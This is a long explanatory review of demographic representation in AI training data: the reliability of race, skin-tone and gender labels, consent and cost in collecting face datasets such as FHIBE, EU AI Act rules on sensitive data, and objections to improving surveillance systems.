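Kirk and colleagues used these scores to simulate what happens when a few people choose a chatbot for everybody. They repeatedly drew a small panel from the US sample, selected the chatbot that the panel scored highest on average, and checked how much other people liked the choice. Smaller panels more often picked a chatbot that the population liked less. Panels of 100 men tended to choose worse for everyone else than representative panels did. Panels of 100 White people chose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100, but worse for people who were not White.

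No chatbot suited everybody. When the most popular one in the US sample appeared beside three others, people chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. The experiment selected among finished chatbots without training any, so it shows that the choice of judges can matter but not how much it would change a trained model. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the PRISM data to study fine-tuning for individual people, which avoids the need to find one answer for a whole group.

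Diverse annotators are of little use if the answers they judge are all alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone who had suffered a loss. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned secular and individualist, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. This figure excludes cases where participants chose a standard answer from one of the models, which was also offered, so it may understate how many people were content with the usual style.

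Developers normally produce the answers for comparison by running a model several times with some randomness. When Zhang and colleagues did this, a set of four answers included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. The share of sets with at least one answer that stressed economic and physical security rose from 30% to 53%.

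They then tested what models could learn from each kind of set, using PRISM's conversations and four common methods of steering or training a model. With PRISM's original answers, all four methods did poorly at moving a model towards any of the values, although the answers came from 21 different chatbots. With the deliberately varied answers from one model, all four did substantially better. The tests measured whether a model could adopt a given set of values, not whether people in the five countries liked the result. They also varied the answers but not the annotators, so the results don't show how much a diverse pool of annotators adds by itself.

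Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, with annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers. For those sets, a developer can therefore keep the proportion of votes instead of relying on one person's choice.

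## Studies of how reliable demographic labels are

Balancing a pool of annotators or a training set by ethnicity or gender requires demographic labels. For race and gender, researchers usually treat a person's own statement as the correct label, because both are partly matters of identity. But what people state can depend on who is asking. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* points out that people may report one race to an anonymous census and another on a mortgage application. Most large collections of faces or names contain no such statements, so their labels come from annotators or software.

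### Racial categories in face datasets

In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) compared four face datasets that use the same racial categories: Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. The datasets contain different faces, so their labels can't be compared directly. Khan and Fu trained a classifier on each dataset's labels and measured how often it agreed with the labels in the other three.

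| Dataset the classifier learned from | Accuracy on new faces from that dataset (%) | Average accuracy on the other three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3 | 72.2 |
| FairFace | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| LAOFIW | 80.9 | 76.5 |
| RFW | 93.0 | 80.8 |

The classifiers' predictions differed from other datasets' labels for 19% to 28% of faces. Some of this disagreement is ordinary classifier error, since the classifiers also misclassified 7% to 19% of faces in their own datasets.

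Khan and Fu then had all four classifiers label the same faces and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. The classifiers often disagreed about the same person in more than one photograph, so chance differences in lighting or pose can't explain all of the disagreement.

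Agreement also varied within the categories. On photographs of eight ethnic groups, it was 0.96 for Koreans, 0.94 for Icelanders and 0.89 for Gambians, but 0.58 for Ethiopians, 0.49 for Sardinians, 0.47 for Filipinos and 0.35 for the Baloch of western South Asia. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode stereotypes, and that the high agreement on Black faces partly reflects a narrow idea of who counts as Black. They had only 27 to 49 pictures of each group, so the values are imprecise, but the differences are large. A team could fill a quota of "Black" faces from one of these datasets and still have few that look Ethiopian.

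The reason the datasets disagree is less clear. Khan and Fu split each one into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Except in LAOFIW, these classifiers agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different datasets did, despite having much less training data. Khan and Fu take this as evidence that the datasets follow conflicting rules. But thirds of one dataset also contain similar people and photographs, which would raise agreement even if every dataset followed the same rule.

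### Skin tone

*Gender Shades* classified skin tone with a scale that the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for white patients, not to describe colour. The scale had four types, based on how easily skin burned and tanned, and gained two more for darker skin in 1988. Doctors assign a type by questioning or examining the patient, whereas computer vision researchers have usually had annotators guess it from photographs.

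Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, compared photographs and self-reported Fitzpatrick types with readings from a hand-held skin colour meter. Their 345 volunteers described themselves as Black (181) or White (164). The lightness of one person's face varied between photographs by 38 or 39 units on average, about three times the 13-unit difference between the two groups' averages. Lightness in photographs from various cameras and days correlated only 0.45 with the meter readings. The correlation rose to 0.78 for photographs from a single day, adjusted for each camera, and to 0.92 for photographs from one camera, corrected against a grey background, but pictures collected from the web have none of these controls.

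Self-reported Fitzpatrick type accounted for 48% of the variation in the meter readings, while self-reported race accounted for 72%. Howard and colleagues therefore advise against using the Fitzpatrick scale to evaluate computer vision. The comparison probably overstates how well race predicts skin tone, because the sample contained only two groups with very different average skin tones. Race would predict skin tone less well in a sample that included South Asian or Latin American people. But within each group, Fitzpatrick type was only weakly related to the readings (a correlation of 0.23).

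A noisy measure of skin tone can also lead researchers to the wrong cause. Howard and colleagues simulated face-matching scores that depended on sex, age and skin lightness but not on race, then used a standard statistical procedure to select the factors that explained the scores. When lightness came from meter readings, the procedure selected lightness in 97.2% of 1,000 runs and wrongly included race in 16.5%. When lightness came from uncontrolled photographs, it selected lightness in only 29.2% of runs and race in 99.6%. This weakens the earlier evidence from police photographs that darker skin does not cause false matches, because the researchers in that earlier work estimated skin tone from the photographs.

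The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a newer scale, with ten steps, to describe how skin looks. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 1,515 pictures of 19 people. Five trained annotators in each of five countries (India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana) rated every picture. The median rating was within one step of Monk's own for 18 of the 19 people, and on average it was equally close in good and bad light.

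Skin tone ratings differed systematically between countries. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India mostly placed one person at steps 3 to 5 of the scale, while those in the United States placed the same person at 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten annotators per picture, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. In a pilot, they also found that dermatologists tended to judge the skin beneath a person's clothes, while photographers judged the skin they could see, so annotators may disagree because they are judging different things.

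Single ratings are much less dependable than a median of 25. For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), one annotator rated 3,564 people on the Monk scale and two others rated 1,000 of them again. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 38.8% of the time and came within one step 88% of the time, compared with the 10% and 28% expected from random choices. One-step errors matter a great deal to a team that wants equal numbers of people at each step, but little to one that only divides people into lighter and darker halves, because only one of the nine boundaries between steps separates the halves.

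Annotators may also use the rest of the face to judge skin tone. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that they agreed more when rating pictures of faces than when rating patches of skin. The extra context may help them allow for the lighting, but it may also lead them to guess a person's race and rate the skin tone to match.

### Gender and race from names

Software that predicts gender from a face or a name can be accurate overall but often wrong about particular groups. *Gender Shades* showed this for faces. For names, *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared predictions with how 19,924 people who had published social science articles described themselves. The most popular tool, genderize.io, got the gender of 4.6% of them wrong. It was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men, which works out at roughly 7% and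 2%. It misgendered 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It was also wrong about all 139 non-binary scholars, because it outputs only "male" or "female".

More training data would not fix many of these errors. Two Mandarin names, one masculine and one feminine, can both become "Zhang Wei" in the Latin alphabet, which drops the characters and tones that distinguish them. If 77% of people named Leslie are women, a tool that labels every Leslie a woman will be wrong 23% of the time.

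Race is harder to predict. Lockhart and colleagues found that the best tool was wrong for 14% of scholars, even when partly correct answers counted as right. Its error rate was below 10% for White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars, but between 55% and 80% for Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African scholars.

Language models can also guess race from names. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested models released in 2025 and older tools on 17,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

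| Tool | Voters labelled (%) | Correct among those labelled (%) | Correct among all voters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyethnicity (full name) | 100 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| WRU (surname and neighbourhood) | 99.6 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| WRU (surname only) | 99.9 | 63.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7 | 78.6 | 71.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5 | 89.3 | 45.1 |

Claude Haiku looks the most accurate if we count only the voters it labelled, but it gave no usable answer for half of the voters. On the voters Haiku labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time. Discarding uncertain predictions also leaves people out. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) predicted transit riders' gender from their first names with 94% accuracy. The researchers considered keeping only predictions with more than 90% confidence, but decided against it because the rule would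 have disproportionately excluded women and riders of colour.

Inferring race from surnames can also misclassify women who take their husband's name. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used voter files from six US states to test a common method that combines surname, first name and neighbourhood. The method correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. In North Carolina, Dasanaike could look up the earlier surnames of women who now shared a surname with a partner of another race. Using the earlier surname raised accuracy from 13.5% to 40.1% for Asian women and from 10.9% to 50.6% for Hispanic women. A team that used current surnames to find Asian women would miss most of those who had taken the surname of a partner of another race.

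### What a 5% error rate does to a balanced dataset

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a pool of 10,000 people, and a labeller is right 95% of the time for both members and non-members.

| | Labelled "member" | Labelled "non-member" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 true members | 950 | 50 |
| 9,000 others | 450 | 8,550 |

Of the 1,400 people labelled "member", 450 (32%) are not members. If a team draws half of its training set from people with that label and half from people without it, only about 34% of the set will be members. To reach 50%, the team would have to draw about 73% of the set from people labelled "member". The problem is worse for smaller groups. If only 1% of the pool belonged to the group, 84% of the "member" labels would be wrong.

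The same errors make gaps in performance look smaller. The earlier system is right for 95% of the large group and 65% of the small one, a gap of 30 points. If its mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, its measured accuracy will be about 75% for people labelled as members of the small group and 95% for those labelled as non-members, a gap of only 20 points. Pipal and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. The share of voters registered as Democrats differed by 53 percentage points between White and Black voters in their sample, and treating each tool's best guess of a voter's race as the truth understated this gap by 36% to 65%.

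Labelling errors can also exaggerate differences between groups. Claude Haiku disproportionately left older Black voters unlabelled, and its labels increased the apparent age gap between White and Black voters from 4.3 years to 10.3.

Some statistical methods can correct group averages without identifying individuals. BIRDiE, for example, starts with each person's probability of belonging to each race and refines it using the outcome being studied. In the test by Pipal and colleagues, it came within 3 points of the true registration gap. It assumes that names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race living in the same place. Dasanaike found that this assumption fails for Asian women with the surname of a partner of another race, who differed politically from other Asian women, and that BIRDiE's estimate of the gender gap in party registration among Asian voters was nearly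 twice the true gap.

A team can check a labeller's accuracy by comparing its labels with how a sample of people describe themselves. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) argues that the error of a name-based tool in a new setting can't be estimated without this check. The sample should come from the population the team is studying, because a tool that is accurate for American voters may not be accurate for Chinese authors.

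### Objections to the categories themselves

Some critics object to racial categories even when annotators apply them consistently. Race is a social status that depends on how people see themselves and how others treat them, and a photograph shows only part of this. Gwilliam and colleagues acknowledge that the balanced dataset in their face experiments puts everyone into one of four races, which sometimes conflicts with how the person identifies. Khan and Fu cite researchers who fear that such labels make race look like a natural fact and so help perpetuate inequality.

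Categories also change meaning between countries. "African American" describes people in Nigeria poorly, and the four-race scheme has no obvious place for people from the Middle East or for Indigenous Americans. Khan and Fu give the example of people in north-east India, who are South Asian by region but may be labelled East Asian by an annotator because of their appearance. The gender a first name suggests can also vary by country, as Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's in Italy.

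People also belong to several groups at once. A dataset that records 2 sexes, 6 ethnicities, 5 age bands and 10 regions has 600 combinations. If 10,000 people were spread evenly, each combination would have about 17, and if the true error rate in one combination were 20%, its estimate would have a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. In practice, many combinations would be empty, and mixed-race people would not fit any of them. Label errors also accumulate. If each of the four labels is independently right 95% of the time, only 81% of people will be in the correct combination.

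The main reply is that a team can't find or fix a gap between groups without some record of who is in them. Hanna and colleagues, cited by Khan and Fu, argue that racial categories cannot be ignored because people are affected by the race others believe them to be. According to *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research*, poor ethnicity data in Scottish health records hid a 68% higher COVID-19 risk among White Gypsy/Travellers. The same review cites a study in which existing US records misclassified more than 80% of people who described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native.

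This reply is stronger for measuring gaps than for filling quotas. In the worked example, the faulty labels still show a 20-point gap, enough to indicate a problem, but a training set balanced with them falls far short of its target. The best label also depends on the question. Self-reported labels are better for checking whether a product serves people who identify with a group, while an annotator's judgement may suit a study of how people or software respond to someone's appearance.

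### Alternatives to racial labels

One alternative to demographic labels is to record physical traits. For *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes* (Yucer, Tektas and colleagues, 2021), an annotator labelled 11,654 people by skin type, eyelids, nose, lips, hair type and hair colour. The researchers then tested a face recogniser on pairs of people with the same combination of traits, and its accuracy ranged from 78.9% to 96.5% across 43 combinations. A second recogniser, trained on racially balanced data, was 89.7% accurate for people with monolid eyes (no crease in the upper lid) and 93.8% for everyone else. Someone collecting training data could use a result like this to look for faces with monolid eyes, which is a more specific target than "Asian faces".

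Yucer and colleagues also report that accuracy varied more between trait groups than between racial groups. That comparison is weak, because they took the racial figures from another study, and many small groups will differ more by chance than four large ones. The smallest combinations of traits contained only about 30 people. A single annotator supplied all the labels, including Fitzpatrick types judged from photographs, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have agreed. Trait labels avoid naming anyone's race, but several of them together could still reveal it.

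Another option is to use more than one measure of skin. Software often reduces skin colour to a single number, the individual typology angle:

angle = arctan((L − 50) / b),

where L is lightness and b runs from blue to yellow. If b is 15, a drop in L from 65 to 55 reduces the angle from 45° to 18°, and Howard and colleagues found much larger differences between photographs of the same person. Matias and colleagues add that the formula ignores redness. Their own software considers the whole picture and came within one step on the Monk scale about 90% of the time, close to the rate at which their annotators agreed with one another. However, it learned mainly from one annotator's ratings, so it may share that annotator's habits. Recording lightness, redness and a human rating separately would at least show when the measures disagree. The evidence for controlling the camera and lighting is stronger,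 but that is possible only for new photographs.

A team can also start from a model's errors and look for groups afterwards. Software gathers test examples that the model represents similarly and often gets wrong, and someone then works out what they have in common. *Slicing Through Bias* used this approach to discover that the X-ray models relied on chest drains. The method needs correct answers for the test examples, but no demographic labels. It can easily miss a group that has few test examples or whose errors have little in common. It also can't confirm that a product treats men and women equally, because the groups it finds may not match any that people recognise.

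Pseudo-balancing uses a model's own guesses in place of true labels to balance training data. Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Without Labels*, applied it to a classifier that labels faces as male or female. The classifier guesses the gender of people in unlabelled photographs, and the method keeps only the confident guesses. It then draws equal numbers of supposed men and women, retrains the classifier on them, and repeats. The researchers tested the retrained classifier on a collection of mostly East Asian faces. The results without true labels use a confidence threshold of 90%.

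| Photographs used for retraining | Accuracy for men (%) | Accuracy for women (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 97.9 | 48.6 |
| FairFace, guesses not balanced | 97.4 | 54.1 |
| FairFace, guesses balanced | 82.4 | 77.3 |
| FairFace, true labels | 95.4 | 79.7 |
| East Asian women only, guesses not balanced | 88.0 | 74.6 |
| East Asian women only, guesses balanced | 90.3 | 44.1 |

With FairFace photographs, pseudo-balancing raised accuracy for women by 29 points but lowered it for men by 16. Retraining on FairFace's true labels gave better results for both, so pseudo-balancing is at best a substitute when a team cannot afford labels.

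Balancing made the results worse when all the photographs showed East Asian women, probably because it requires half the training examples to be labelled "men", and in a pool of women every one of those labels is wrong. Another version of the method, which adjusts its confidence threshold as it trains, did benefit from balancing on the same pool, but its overall accuracy of 71.9% was still below the original classifier's 73.3%.

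A team therefore needs to know roughly who is in its unlabelled pool before it uses pseudo-balancing. The successful case used photographs from FairFace, which were already balanced by race, and that balancing had required racial labels. Pseudo-balancing also worked here because gender was both the group being balanced and what the classifier was learning to predict. A model that detects skin cancer does not predict a patient's ethnicity, so a team that wanted to balance its training data by ethnicity would need a second model to predict it, and those predictions would contain errors.

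## Collection projects and the law: consent, cost and limits on demographic data

People's own statements are usually the best demographic labels, but collecting them means finding the people, explaining the project and asking permission. Most builders of image datasets have skipped this step. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 human image datasets that researchers have used to test fairness. Most consisted of pictures copied from the web, and only four mentioned consent. The creators of seven well-known ones had since withdrawn them.

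### A million faces from Flickr

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photographs meant to help researchers build face-analysis software that works for more kinds of people. IBM took the photographs from a public set of more than 100 million Flickr pictures. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), software did most of the labelling, using ten schemes that covered features including facial measurements, pose, age and gender. IBM's own paper, *Diversity in Faces* (2019), acknowledges that Flickr's users are a skewed group. Measuring their faces in more detail could not add the kinds of face missing from Flickr.

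IBM did not ask the people in the pictures for consent, as Kahn (2019) points out in *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?* Xiang and colleagues note that dataset builders often assume a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a picture, also covers privacy. But the copyright holder grants the licence, and this is usually the photographer, who may not be the person in the picture.

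Illinois's unusually strict Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry, and lets people sue companies that break the rule. In 2020, Illinois residents whose photographs were in IBM's face dataset sued IBM and four companies that had allegedly obtained it (Amazon, FaceFirst, Google and Microsoft). In the complaint against IBM, published by Docket Alarm (2020), the plaintiffs asked the court to make IBM delete the face data and recover it from everyone who had received it. IBM argued that the law exempts photographs, but the judge rejected this and let most of the claims proceed, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*.

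Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that the plaintiffs later agreed with IBM and FaceFirst to end those two cases. Microsoft and Amazon won their cases without a trial in October 2022. Google won a dismissal in March 2024, but the plaintiffs amended their complaint. Google settled in 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*.

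No court therefore made a final ruling on whether IBM's scans broke the law. Microsoft and Amazon won mainly because the relevant events had not taken place primarily in Illinois. The plaintiffs' claim that the two companies had profited unfairly from the dataset also failed, because neither had used it to improve its products. A company that had used the pictures as intended would not have had that defence. Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022) explains that Microsoft and Amazon had both downloaded the dataset to see whether it would make their face recognition work for a wider range of people, then decided against using it.

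### Face scans for a $5 gift card

In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported on a Google project to collect scans of darker-skinned faces. Google said it wanted the face-unlock feature on its Pixel 4 phone to be as fair as possible, and earlier datasets contained too few such faces. Workers from the staffing company Randstad offered people $5 gift cards to fill in a demographic survey and play a "selfie game", with tasks such as following a dot on a phone screen. Kahn writes that the workers did not make clear that the phone was recording images to train face recognition. They approached students, homeless people and people attending the BET Awards, many of whom later said they had not known what they were agreeing to.

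Some workers said managers had told them to seek out homeless people, who would be unlikely to understand the terms or talk to the press. Workers also described pressing people to sign the consent form without reading it, according to press reports reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color*. The city of Atlanta complained, and Google suspended the project, according to The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4's facial recognition* (2019). Google said it was investigating Randstad for breaking its rules on transparency and consent.

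The participants had signed forms, so the project would have passed a check that only counted signatures. The low payment probably made matters worse, because a project that needs many people from one group and pays $5 each will recruit most easily among those who badly need $5, and they are the least free to refuse.

### FHIBE, a dataset built on consent

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in 2025, is an example of a more careful project. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories.

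Sony hired outside companies to recruit people online. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, list what the invitation had to explain, including the project's goal, the pay range, the fact that the pictures would be public, and risks such as deepfakes. Sony barred the recruiters from rewarding participants for bringing in others. Recruiters could give technical help but could not guide people through signing up, because that might make them feel rushed while reading the consent form. Participants had to be adults, and they had to pass a short English test because all the materials were in English.

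Everyone who supplied or labelled pictures was to earn at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time. The median payment to the people photographed was 12 times the applicable minimum.

Participants reported their age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone, hair type and many other traits. Sony asked for pronouns because people usually make them public, whereas gender identity can be sensitive. It asked for ancestry rather than race because racial categories differ between countries. Paid annotators labelled only what was visible in the picture, such as the angle of the head. Participants could also report a disability or pregnancy, but Sony publishes only totals for these.

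Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then removes their pictures, issues a new version of the dataset and emails every registered user asking them to delete the old one. It also tries to replace the lost pictures with similar ones. Withdrawal can't undo research or software that others have already derived from the pictures, and the consent form explained this.

FHIBE's terms of use allow companies and researchers to test systems with it, but to train only methods that detect or reduce bias. They also forbid users to identify the people pictured, or to evaluate tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition. A team can therefore use FHIBE to find out which people its system works poorly for, but will usually need other pictures to train a better one.

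Sony released only 36% of the pictures it collected.

| Stage | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Collected | 28,703 |
| Removed for poor quality or not following the instructions | 6,868 |
| Removed for faulty consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
| Removed because the sender might not be the person pictured | 3,848 |
| Removed for other reasons | 1,814 |
| Released | 10,318 |

Sony let people send in old photographs, so someone could impersonate a stranger by copying their pictures from the web. Recruiters paid more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which made impersonating them more profitable. After Sony had removed the suspicious pictures, a checker searched the web for 400 of the remaining people and found 14 of them (3.5%). Sony removed those 14, but at the same rate about 57 more would remain among the roughly 1,600 people not checked. This is only a rough guide to impersonation,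 because people also post genuine pictures of themselves, and a web search will miss some stolen ones.

Even with careful recruitment and good pay, Sony did not get the roughly equal numbers it had asked for in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. In the released set, 44.7% of the pictures come from Africa and 4.4% from Europe, and older people are scarce. Removing suspicious pictures contributed to the imbalance, because they more often showed older people and people with lighter skin. Sony also excluded residents of mainland China and of countries under US sanctions. It excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington too, probably because of those states' privacy laws. These four states have more than a quarter of the US population. A strict privacy law can protect people from misuse of their pictures but also keep them out of the datasets that companies use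 to check for bias.

FHIBE's pictures are less varied than those in web collections, and people are usually closer to the camera and in the centre of the frame. Xiang and colleagues think this is probably one reason models did better on FHIBE than on web pictures in many tasks. A good score on FHIBE may therefore overstate how well a system works on ordinary photographs.

### What collection costs

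Few projects publish their costs. Xiang and colleagues examined 27 datasets and found published costs for only one. They also compared FHIBE with GeoDE, the set of commissioned photographs of common objects.

| | GeoDE | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures released | 61,940 | 10,318 |
| Cost of collection | About $67,000 | About $308,500 |
| Cost per picture released | $1.08 | $29.90 |
| Cost per picture released, with fixed costs | Not reported | $73.50 |

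Sony itself puts the cost at $10.75 per picture, but that counts the pictures it discarded as well as those it kept. The fixed costs of about $450,000 covered quality checks, legal services and a data platform. Neither project's figures include researchers' time, and 25 people at Sony worked on FHIBE at least part-time over two to three years.

Consent explains only part of the difference between $1.08 and $29.90. Ramaswamy and colleagues also paid their contributors and got permission to use the pictures, but they told contributors to avoid photographing people. That removed most of the privacy work, and each picture needed little labelling beyond the name of an object. The clearest cost of consent in Sony's accounts is the 5,855 pictures with faulty forms. At $10.75 each, they cost about $63,000, a fifth of the collection budget.

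At these prices, paid collection is realistic mainly for test sets and for small, well-chosen additions to a training set. A set of 3,000 pictures for fine-tuning or testing would cost about $3,200 at GeoDE's price and $90,000 at FHIBE's. A set the size of BUPT-BalancedFace, which has 1.3 million pictures, would cost about $39 million at FHIBE's collection cost per released picture. Ten billion pictures, the number each vision-language model processed in the experiment on English captions, would cost $10.8 billion even at GeoDE's lower price.

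### European law on demographic data

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including those used in biometrics, hiring, education and access to essential services. The European Commission's current text of *Article 10*, which covers data, requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups the system is meant for, and reflect the geographical, behavioural and other conditions in which customers will use it. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them.

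The article does not define "sufficiently representative" or set each group's share of the data. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a proportional sample and one that triples the group's share might both qualify. The requirement about the place of use is more specific. A provider that sells a diagnostic system to Portuguese clinics would find it hard to rely only on records from American hospitals, even if those records were well balanced by ethnicity.

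A provider usually needs to record people's ethnicity to check whether its data represent ethnic groups, but EU data-protection law generally forbids recording it. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the "special categories" of personal data that the law restricts, including racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health, sexual orientation, and biometric data that identify a person. Companies may process such data only under an exception, such as explicit consent. Age and sex are not on the list, so balancing a dataset by sex is legally easier than balancing it by ethnicity.

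Article 10(5) of the original AI Act contained an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader exception in a new Article 4a. The new exception also covers other AI systems and models, and organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it.

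Article 4a permits this only where it is "strictly necessary" and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. The organisation must secure the data, limit who can see them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It must also record why it needed them.

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal required only that the processing of sensitive data for bias correction be "necessary". In January 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities named this use of sensitive data among their main concerns about the proposal, Mondaq reports. The Council and the European Parliament then restored the stricter wording, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

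These conditions suit a company checking its own product but not public datasets, because a company that relies on Article 4a can't pass the data to outside researchers. A project like FHIBE has to rely on consent instead. The duty to delete also makes it harder to test the next version of a product on the same people.

The Digital Omnibus also delayed Article 10, which had been due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 4a already applies, so as of December 2026 companies may use sensitive data to look for bias, but Article 10 doesn't yet require them to have representative data.

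Systems already on the market when Article 10 takes effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool launched in 2027 could therefore keep an unrepresentative training set for years if its maker does not significantly change the design.

### Documentation and disclosure

For health data, the most detailed guidance is voluntary. The STANDING Together recommendations, published in 2024, draw on contributions from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Under the 29 recommendations, people who build health datasets should document who is in the data and what its limitations are, and people who use the datasets should check whether those limitations could make a system work worse for some groups. Missing documentation counts as a limitation too. The recommendations are meant to prompt questions,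 not to serve as a checklist, so a team can follow them and still have a dataset with few patients from some groups, but following them lets a hospital find this out before it buys the system.

Disclosure laws for general-purpose AI require much less detail. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics such as sources, personal information and filtering. The EU's AI Act also requires a summary. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the early Californian disclosures as vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists broad categories such as public websites, licensed datasets, synthetic data and data from users.

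Such a summary confirms that a company trained its model on web pages, but a Yoruba speaker could not learn from it how much Yoruba the training data contained or how much a quality filter removed. Orr adds that the disclosures do not explain why developers chose particular data or how their web crawlers select pages. More detail could help, but copyright lawsuits give companies an incentive to disclose little, and the AI company xAI is challenging the Californian law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets.

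### Inclusion in surveillance systems

Some critics oppose making face recognition more accurate for the people it now fails. When the Google project became public, Malkia Devich Cyril of the racial justice organisation MediaJustice argued that nobody should try to make the technology easier to use against people of colour. The argument, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition*, rests on existing racial bias in policing and counter-terrorism. If police already watch a group more closely than others, software that recognises its members reliably may add to the harm.

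Better accuracy can increase the number of mistakes if it leads people to use a system more. Suppose police run 1,000 searches a year on photographs of people from one group, and 2% produce a false match, for a total of 20. A better training set halves the rate to 1%. If the police then trust the software more and run 3,000 searches, they get 30 false matches. Correct matches increase too, and critics would count many of those as harm if the photographs came from a peaceful protest.

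The case for including a group in the training data starts from the fact that police already use face recognition software. False matches have led to wrongful arrests, and they are far more common for some groups than for others. Members of a group left out of the training data are still included in searches, and the omission probably makes false matches more likely for them. The objection to inclusion is stronger if poor accuracy discourages police and companies from using the software, but there is reason to doubt that it does. Rite Aid, for instance, used face recognition in its stores even though it produced many false alarms.

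The balance also depends on how the data is used. Someone whose phone does not recognise them, or whose skin cancer goes undetected, gains from better data. But the same photographs can often train both a phone's unlocking feature and a police search tool, so people who agree to one use need some protection against the other. FHIBE's terms offer this by forbidding any use with law-enforcement tools, but the ban also prevents civil rights groups from using FHIBE to show that a police system is biased.

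A team can sometimes improve accuracy for a group without collecting more of its members' faces. Xiang and colleagues found that three face-verification models were less accurate for people with the pronouns "she/her", and traced the difference to the greater variety of their hairstyles. They suggest making the models more robust to changes of hairstyle, which would avoid further exposing groups that already receive too much attention.

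Individual consent cannot fully answer the objection. If data from a thousand volunteers makes a system better at recognising people who look like them, those people include some who would have refused to take part. Legal limits on when police may search for a face would protect them whatever the training data contained.
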